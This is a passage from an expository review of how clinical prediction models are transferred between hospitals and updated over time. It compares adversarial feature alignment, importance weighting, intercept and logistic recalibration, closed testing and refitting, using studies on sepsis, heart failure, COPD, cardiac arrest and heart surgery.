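Alignment can also fail when disease rates are equal. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, values at the first site are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 are positive. At the second site, they are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 are positive. Half the cases at each site are positive, and the single rule "positive between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every case at both sites correctly.

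Adding 1 to every value at the first site and subtracting 1 from every value at the second gives both sites the same distribution, from 0 to 1. But the positive cases are now in the upper half at the first site and the lower half at the second. Any rule that classifies a value correctly at one site therefore misclassifies it at the other, so its error rates at the two sites add up to 100%.

Zhao and colleagues also tested adversarial alignment on images of handwritten and printed digits, using collections with different proportions of each digit. Accuracy on the new collection rose during the first few training steps and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original training data kept rising. Without local labels, a hospital could not detect such a fall and would not know when to stop training.

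### Weighting by class and other replies

One response is to weight patients so that the disease rates match before aligning the features. In the example with rates of 10% and 30%, each septic patient at A gets a weight of 3 (30/10) and each other patient a weight of 0.78 (70/90). Septic patients then make up 30% of A's weighted data, the same share as at the other hospital, so alignment no longer has to pair septic patients with non-septic ones. These weights depend only on the diagnosis, unlike importance weights that favour patients who resemble those at the new hospital.

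*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) develops this approach, describing ordinary alignment as "fundamentally flawed" when disease rates differ. It seeks learned features that have the same distribution within each class. The odds correction makes the same assumption about the original measurements.

The hospital still needs to know its disease rate. If it estimates the rate from unlabelled predictions, it can mistake high readings from a machine that reads 20% high for more disease, and the weights will then be wrong.

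*Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) combines weights with aligned features and gives an upper limit on the error at a new site. The limit has three parts: the error at the original site, the remaining difference between the sites' features, and the error that the best shared classifier would make using those features. Stronger alignment reduces the difference between the features but can increase the best shared classifier's error. Measuring that error requires labels from the new site, so a hospital without labels cannot tell whether alignment has increased it.

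### Recent work on health records and X-rays

Alignment can also let doctors inspect what it removes. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents ExtraCare, which splits each patient's representation into two parts. One part predicts diagnoses and has a similar average at both sites. The other contains site-specific information, and the researchers train a classifier to identify the site from it.

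ExtraCare also expresses the representation as a small number of active components. Switching off one component shows which diagnosis codes become more or less likely and whether the predicted site changes. In one patient, unspecified anxiety disorder was linked both to components that predicted diagnoses and to components that identified the site. A doctor could notice from this that alignment was treating a real illness as a difference between sites, but the analysis cannot establish whether the illness itself differs between sites or only how it is recorded.

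The researchers tested heart failure predictions on patients from other US regions, using the eICU database, and on patients from later years, using records from OCHIN, a network of clinics.

| Method | AUC, other regions | AUC, later years |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 0.845 | 0.914 |
| Standard adversarial alignment | 0.854 | 0.928 |
| ExtraCare | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| Trained on the new patients' labels | 0.925 | 0.972 |

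ExtraCare recovered most of the loss in both tests. But Hu and colleagues assume that patients with the same record have the same risk everywhere, which isn't true if sites record the same illness differently. The loss between regions without alignment is also surprisingly large, since mortality models in the same database lost almost no AUC when moved between regions.

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites two less encouraging studies. In one, several leading methods failed to improve mortality predictions across eICU hospitals. In the other, such methods failed across years in MIMIC.

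Jeanselme and colleagues' own model, DeepJoint, predicts survival from laboratory tests in the first 24 hours of intensive care, and also learns to predict when staff will order the next tests and which ones. It is meant to learn features that remain useful when testing routines change, and does not align two hospitals' data. They trained it on weekday admissions in MIMIC and tested it on weekend admissions. Its overall C-statistic differed by an average of 0.011 from that of a version trained on weekend patients. The difference was also 0.011 for a model that used the timing of tests only as an input, and 0.016 for one that ignored timing. The standard deviations were about 0.01, so the test does not establish that DeepJoint transfers better. Switching from weekdays to weekends at one hospital is also a much smaller change than switching hospitals.

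Hospitals may not record the same variables. *Domain-invariant Clinical Representation Learning by Bridging Data Distribution Shift across EMR Datasets* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses adversarial alignment only for the variables that both sites record. For each variable found only at the new site, the method starts with the weights for the original site's variable whose values change over time in the most similar way. It then fine-tunes the whole model on local outcomes. On one dataset, its mean squared error was 4.3% lower than that of the best competing method.

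In *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection*, Hossain, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested alignment by gradient reversal on all 20 ordered pairs of five chest X-ray collections. The average AUC was 0.866 with alignment and 0.830 without it. The gain is probably exaggerated, because they reported the highest AUC each aligned network reached during training, which they identified using the new collection's labels. They state that a hospital without labels should not expect the same performance.

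The test also largely avoided unequal disease rates. Three of the collections contained equal numbers of pneumonia and normal X-rays by design, and the researchers balanced the training batches from the original collection, so the rates were equal during alignment in 12 of the 20 pairs. By contrast, when the NIH and Stanford pretraining study used adversarial alignment, the AUC for pneumonia fell.

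Hossain and colleagues also found that, in all ten pairs of collections, alignment worked better from the collection where pneumonia and normal X-rays overlapped more to the one where they overlapped less. Collections where the two were easy to separate gave high AUCs as the new site but were worse as training data. This pattern comes from only five collections, so it is a hypothesis for larger studies to test.

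### Missing calibration results

None of these studies of clinical data reports a calibration slope or compares alignment with simple recalibration. Ding and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues measure only the AUC. Khoshnevisan and Chi add accuracy, sensitivity and the share of alerts that are correct. Jeanselme and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome, which reflects both discrimination and calibration. Hu and colleagues report a "Quadrant Calibration Error", which measures the quality of their explanations, not of the predicted probabilities.

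Recalibration could not have matched the gains in AUC. But it could have changed the unaligned models' accuracy and sensitivity at a fixed threshold, and might have given better probabilities than alignment did. A fair comparison would give both methods the same local labels and report calibration and net benefit as well as AUC.

SPSSOT would almost certainly need recalibration before doctors could use its probabilities. Half of its labelled training records were positive, compared with only 10.7% of the competition's records and 5.8% of MIMIC's. If this balancing were the only distortion, correcting it would require dividing the predicted odds by about 8 for the competition data and 16 for MIMIC. A predicted risk of 50% would then become 10.7% or 5.8%, respectively.

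## Recalibration, local fitting and weighting compared in simulations and Swedish heart patients

A hospital that has its own labelled patients and another site's records can fit a model to its own patients alone, recalibrate a model fitted to the other site's records, or pool the two groups and give more weight to patients from the other site who resemble its own. Researchers can seldom tell from real data why one method did better than another, because hospitals differ in several unknown ways at once. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the methods on simulated patients, for whom they had set every difference themselves.

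The simulations covered 2,592 scenarios, each run 200 times. In the scenarios described most fully, 14 measured predictors and one unmeasured predictor determined each patient's risk, and about 10% of local patients had the outcome. Old and local patients came from two populations. After fitting, the models were tested on 100,000 further local patients, so no method benefited from being scored on the patients used to fit it, as the updates in the cardiovascular trials did. All the models were logistic regressions, so the results may not hold for decision trees or neural networks.

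### How a membership model sets the weights

Importance weighting requires a measure of how closely each old patient resembles the new hospital's patients. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models*, get it from a membership model. This is a logistic regression that uses a patient's characteristics, but not the outcome, to estimate the probability that the patient belongs to the new hospital. Each old patient's weight is then:

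weight = odds of belonging to the new hospital × (number of old patients / number of new patients), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose the old hospital has 900 patients, the new one has 100, and the membership model uses only age group.

| Age | Old patients | New patients | Odds of belonging to the new hospital | Odds × 9 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 450 | 10 | 0.022 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
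| 50 to 70 | 360 | 40 | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |
| Over 70 | 90 | 50 | 0.556 | 5 | 1 |

Multiplying by 9 allows for the old hospital's larger number of patients. The method then fits the prediction model to all 1,000 patients. New patients count fully, and each old patient's contribution to the error is multiplied by their weight, so the 900 old patients count as 540. Without the maximum weight of 1, the 90 oldest would count as 450, and the model's coefficients would seem more certain than they are. But the maximum also leaves people over 70 as only 17% of the weighted old patients, compared with half of the new hospital's patients. An extra term gives the new hospital its own intercept.

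In a covariate shift, weights help when the model is only roughly right, but a correct model fitted to enough of the original patients doesn't need them. If risk rises slowly until 70 and steeply afterwards, a straight line fitted mostly to people in their forties will be wrong for people in their eighties. Giving the younger patients less weight moves the line closer to the true risk at the ages of the new hospital's patients.

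### Results for each kind of shift

In the main results, a quarter of the patients were local, just enough to meet a widely used minimum for developing a new model. When the two populations were identical, the model fitted only to local patients did worst, with a median AUC of 0.781 and a median calibration slope of 0.87. The minimum is usually chosen to give a slope of about 0.9, so this is roughly the accepted amount of overfitting. Logistic recalibration gave median slopes of 0.95 to 0.98.

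The results changed little under a moderate covariate shift, in which the average of one predictor differed by 0.8 standard deviations. They also changed little when a higher baseline risk doubled the outcome rate among old patients to 20%, because every method that used old data also estimated a new intercept. Importance weighting and recalibration then had practically the same AUC, about 0.012 higher than that of local fitting.

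The methods differed more clearly under an association shift, in which one predictor had a coefficient of 0.9 in the old population and 0.5 in the local one. Intercept recalibration keeps the old coefficients, so its predictions were too extreme. Its median calibration slope was 0.81 when Elayan and colleagues fitted the original model to both populations and 0.75 when they fitted it only to patients from the old population. Logistic recalibration kept the predictions well calibrated on average by shrinking all 14 coefficients to make up for the one that was too large, so it could not correct the ranking of patients by risk.

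The next table shows the results when all three differences occurred together. The last column, estimated from the medians and ranges, combines how far a method's slope typically lay from 1 with how much the slope varied between runs.

| Method | Median slope | Range of 95% of runs | Typical distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local patients only | 0.730 | 0.539–0.952 | 0.29 |
| Intercept recalibration, model from old patients | 0.745 | 0.655–0.834 | 0.26 |
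| Intercept recalibration, model from both groups | 0.754 | 0.673–0.829 | 0.25 |
| Importance weighting | 0.807 | 0.694–0.932 | 0.20 |
| Logistic recalibration, model from both groups | 0.954 | 0.719–1.239 | 0.14 |
| Logistic recalibration, model from old patients | 0.995 | 0.740–1.289 | 0.14 |

Elayan and colleagues warn that logistic recalibration is unstable and recommend their own method, importance weighting. The slopes under combined shifts do not support that preference. Those from logistic recalibration varied more, but mostly upwards, and the lowest was still higher than the lowest from weighting. A slope of 1.24 is also an error, because it means the predictions are not extreme enough, but on average logistic recalibration came closer to 1. Weighting does give more predictable results, which a hospital that updates its model only once may value.

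It is also unclear why weighting did better than intercept recalibration after an association shift. The weights depend only on patients' characteristics, so they do not respond to a change in a coefficient. When characteristics have the same distribution in both populations, every weight should be close to 1. Chance error in the membership model may explain the result. Weights can fall below 1 but not rise above it, so such errors reduce the total weight of the old patients and give local patients more influence on the coefficients. Elayan and colleagues also tried adding the outcome to the membership model, which would let the weights respond to a change in risk, but this gave worse results after a change in baseline risk or an association shift.

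### When old data help and when the weights collapse

Old data helped most when local patients were scarce. With the smallest total sample, the methods that used old data had AUCs 0.03 to 0.04 higher than local fitting, and slopes 0.24 to 0.40 higher. With four times as many patients, the gains fell to less than 0.01 in AUC and 0.07 to 0.12 in slope. These gains are close to a best case, because the old and local patients in these comparisons came from the same population.

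Weighting made almost no use of the old data when the populations hardly overlapped. In one scenario, the average of one predictor differed by four standard deviations between the old and local patients. Judging by that predictor alone, a typical old patient would get a weight of about 0.0003, so the weighted model was almost the same as one fitted only to local patients, and both did worse than recalibration. The simulation favoured recalibration here because each predictor had a straight-line effect on the log-odds across its whole range. A real hospital could not be sure that a relationship found in such different patients would hold for its own.

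The weights can also fall almost to zero for patients in the old group who are clearly informative. In their 2025 paper, Elayan and colleagues used heart attack patients over 75 as the old group and those aged 75 or under as the new one. Age separated the groups perfectly, so the old group's weights fell almost to zero, even for 76-year-olds, who are very similar to 74-year-olds. With 20,000 patients in the new group, weighting and local fitting both had a slope of 0.77.

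When the age ranges overlapped, with old patients aged 18 to 80 and new patients aged 57 to 103, the 92,734 old patients had an effective sample size of 44,283 after weighting. With 20,000 new patients, weighting had a calibration slope of 0.98. With 73,660 new patients, local fitting was slightly better, with a slope of 0.95 compared with 0.92 for weighting.

### Predicting cardiac arrest in Lund

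These heart attack patients came from SWEDEHEART, a Swedish national registry. In the 2026 study, Elayan and colleagues used it to build a model for one hospital, in Lund. The model predicts cardiac arrest outside hospital within 90 days, from age, sex, diabetes, atrial fibrillation, body mass index, kidney function and how strongly the heart pumps. Lund had 6,718 patients, and the other centres had 159,903.

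Local fitting again had the lowest AUC and calibration slope. Logistic recalibration had slopes close to 1, but they varied widely between bootstrap samples, which are random samples drawn with replacement from the same patients. Weighting had a slope slightly closer to 1 than intercept recalibration did.

The ranking of the methods agrees with the simulations, but there are too few cardiac arrests in the data to add much support. Only 0.21% of patients in the registry had one, which would mean about 14 in Lund. By the usual criteria, developing a new model for this outcome requires about 33,000 patients, five times as many as Lund had. The same few cardiac arrests also had to be used for testing. Old data may also be more useful in Sweden than elsewhere, because Swedish hospitals follow national guidelines and treat similar patients.

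### Deaths from lung disease in England

Elayan, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, had far more outcomes. They rebuilt a published model that predicts death within five years of a COPD diagnosis, using 55,593 English patients diagnosed between 2004 and September 2012, and tested it on patients diagnosed later. For each of the two regional tests, they left that region's patients out of the original data.

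| Later patients | Number | Predicted to die | Died | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All regions | 10,907 | 24% | 21% | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| London | 1,492 | 25% | 19% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| North East | 235 | 25% | 25% | 0.79 | 1.01 |

The model ranked patients equally well everywhere and its slope was nearly right, so the only substantial error was in the average risk, which one new constant could correct. For all regions together, every method removed the error, including local fitting, which used data on more than 2,000 deaths.

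In the North East, the model needed no correction, and only about 59 of the region's 235 later patients died. After a correction for overfitting, local fitting had a slope of 0.29 and an AUC of 0.73, while weighting had a slope of 0.77 and an AUC of 0.75. Both forms of recalibration left the model about as good as before. A hospital therefore risks little by recalibrating a model that already works well, but refitting it on a small sample can make it much worse.

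Elayan and colleagues also tested whether developers could have reduced the error before later patients arrived. They treated the 16,525 patients diagnosed from 2010 onwards as the local group and the 39,068 earlier ones as the old group, then applied each method. On patients diagnosed after September 2012, the updated models overestimated deaths by 0.8 to 0.9 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the original model. All the methods did about equally well, so the important step was matching the average predicted risk to recent patients. In this paper, the team suggests intercept recalibration as the simple choice and weighting only as a possible alternative.

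### Letting the data choose the update

In practice, a hospital doesn't know which kind of shift it faces. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2016), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, propose a series of tests that selects the smallest update the local data justify:

1. Compare a fully refitted model with the original. If the refitted model does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
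2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with intercept recalibration. If it does not fit significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare it with logistic recalibration. If it does not fit significantly better, use logistic recalibration. If it does, use the refitted model.

Each step is a likelihood ratio test, which measures how much more probable the observed outcomes are under the refitted model, allowing for the number of extra coefficients. Testing every update separately against the original would make it more likely that an update looks necessary by chance. With the ordered tests, the procedure changed a correct model in 5% to 8% of simulated samples, close to the intended 5%. The hospital needs the original model's coefficients but not the patient data used to develop it.

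Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on three models. One predicts whether a prostate cancer is harmless, another whether a patient will die within six months of a brain injury, and the third whether a feverish child has a serious bacterial infection.

| | Prostate cancer | Brain injury | Feverish children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local patients | 278 | 822 | 2,019 |
| Outcome rate, original patients | 20% | 24% | 13% |
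| Outcome rate, local patients | 49% | 34% | 11% |
| Calibration intercept | 2.58 | −0.01 | −0.18 |
| Calibration slope | 1.01 | 1.25 | 0.96 |
| Update selected | New intercept | Refitting | Refitting |
| AUC, original model | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| AUC, refitted model | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

For prostate cancer, the first test was highly significant, but the second was not (P = 0.40), so the procedure changed only the intercept. Refitting all seven coefficients would have lowered the slope to 0.86 without raising the AUC.

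In the first two examples, an odds correction based on two outcome rates would have been badly wrong. For prostate cancer, it would have multiplied the odds by about 4, while the correct intercept multiplies them by 13. For brain injury, it would have raised the odds by about 60%, but the average prediction was already right because the local patients' characteristics explained their higher mortality.

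In the third example, the procedure selected refitting although the original model was already good and the AUC rose by only 0.01. In a large enough sample, a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The tests measure the evidence that coefficients have changed, so a hospital still has to judge whether the improvement is worth the effort.

Other researchers have since used the procedure. *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* extends it to models with more than two possible outcomes, and *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI* uses it to update two models of early death after heart valve implantation in the Netherlands.

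### Updating a lung transplant model every quarter

The procedure did poorly when researchers applied it repeatedly to small samples. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) fitted a model of death within a year of a lung transplant to 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died. Only 13.2% of the 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015 died. The researchers updated the model at regular intervals, using the patients since the last update, and tested each version on the patients who came next. A three-month period had on average 456 patients and 60 deaths.

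| Strategy | AUC, updated quarterly | Slope, updated quarterly | AUC, updated every two years | Slope, updated every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.603 | 0.791 |
| Intercept recalibration | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.605 | 0.755 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
| Closed testing | 0.575 | 0.118 | 0.602 | 0.577 |
| Refitting | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.601 | 0.570 |

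Refitting estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths. In 7 of the 24 quarters, nobody had a large rise in creatinine, one of the model's predictors, so the data contained no information about its effect. Closed testing made no change in 12 quarters, recalibrated the model in 7 and refitted it in 5. Each update started from the previous version, so the overfitted coefficients remained in use until the next refit. A few extreme predictions could produce a slope of 0.118, so the slope doesn't show that most of the predictions were useless. The average squared error of the predictions was 0.116 with closed testing, 0.113 with either form of recalibration and 0.118 with no updates.

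Most of the benefit of recalibration came from correcting the average risk as mortality fell. Logistic recalibration worked better with more data. When Schnellinger and colleagues used the latest two years of patients for each quarterly update, the calibration slope with logistic recalibration rose to 0.917, compared with 0.803 for intercept recalibration and 0.635 for closed testing. No strategy raised the AUC above 0.61, so the model still ranked patients poorly however often they updated it.

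Closed testing does require fewer updates, which matters if a regulator has to approve each one. A hospital could keep this advantage and avoid most of the damage by ruling out refitting until it has enough outcomes.

Updating on recent patients also assumes that all of them belong to the changed population. When a change affects only some patients at first, as COVID-19 did, recent records include patients from both the old and new populations. In *TRACER*, Yan, Tian and colleagues (2025) estimate which visits belong to the new population and adapt the model accordingly. They report better discrimination and calibration in predicting which emergency patients hospitals would admit as the pandemic arrived.

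### Heart surgery models with thousands of deaths

Refitting is much safer with abundant data. In *A review of statistical updating methods for clinical prediction models*, Su, Jaki and colleagues updated EuroSCORE and its successor, EuroSCORE II, on 85,297 coronary bypass operations in Britain, about 2,280 of which ended in death. They tested the updated models on 42,649 later operations.

| Update | EuroSCORE, AUC | EuroSCORE, intercept | EuroSCORE II, AUC | EuroSCORE II, intercept |
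|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.819 | −1.06 | 0.828 | −0.20 |
| Intercept recalibration | 0.819 | −0.07 | 0.828 | −0.10 |
| Logistic recalibration | 0.819 | −0.06 | 0.828 | −0.11 |
| Refitting | 0.829 | −0.03 | 0.834 | −0.11 |
| Monthly updating | 0.829 | −0.05 | 0.835 | −0.11 |

The slopes were between 0.97 and 1.01 throughout. A new intercept corrected most of EuroSCORE's error, and refitting added 0.010 to its AUC. EuroSCORE II, which was based on patients from 2010, gained less from each update.

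The monthly method treats the current coefficients as prior knowledge and combines them with each month's data. A forgetting factor of 0.99 slightly reduces the weight of past data every month, so after the study's 38 months, the first month's data counted about 68% as much as the latest. This method did no better here than a single refit. With it, a hospital doesn't have to decide when to update, but doctors may object to a model that changes every month.

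Su and colleagues also combined the two models by stacked regression, which extends logistic recalibration to more than one model. The hospital fits a logistic regression to its own patients, with each model's linear predictor as a variable. The multipliers were 0.90 for EuroSCORE II and 0.18 for the older EuroSCORE. The AUC was 0.830, hardly better than that of EuroSCORE II alone, because the two models use similar predictors.

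### Weighting towards an average population

All these methods require data from the hospital that will use the model, and developers often lack it. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* tests weighting towards an average population instead. The researchers studied cancer recurrence after surgery for colorectal tumours that had spread to the liver, at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. They sorted each hospital's patients into eight bands of predicted risk. They weighted each band by its expected share of patients in a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies), divided by its share at the hospital. If a band held 10% of the hospital's patients instead of the expected 20%, each patient in it counted twice.

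The researchers trained decision-tree models at one hospital and tested them at the others. Weighting reduced the average calibration error for three of five groups treated with surgery alone and four of five groups treated with surgery and chemotherapy. The reductions ranged from about 5% to more than 50%, and weighting hardly changed how the models ranked patients.

The researchers believe the weights mainly correct for differences in the risk of similar patients. This is doubtful, because patients in the same band get the same weight whether or not their cancer returned, so weighting doesn't change the recurrence rate within each band. The weights may instead have changed how the tree models, trained on as few as 70 patients, grouped people.

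The study suggests that hospitals choosing between published models pick one developed on patients with a similar outcome rate. The share of surgery-only patients alive without recurrence after five years ranged from 22% to 62% across hospitals. The more two hospitals differed in this share, the larger the calibration error when a model developed at one was used at the other (correlation 0.80). The model from Johns Hopkins in Baltimore, where recurrence was common, was off by less than 10 percentage points on average at two other high-risk hospitals, but by almost 35 points in Graz, Austria, where recurrence was much rarer. A new intercept might have removed much of that error, but the researchers did not test one.

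Even at a hospital with a similar outcome rate, a model may be of little use. The Graz model was fairly well calibrated at the Cleveland Clinic, where recurrence was also less common. But it gave almost every patient there a risk between 20% and 45%, and its net benefit was hardly better than that of treating everyone.
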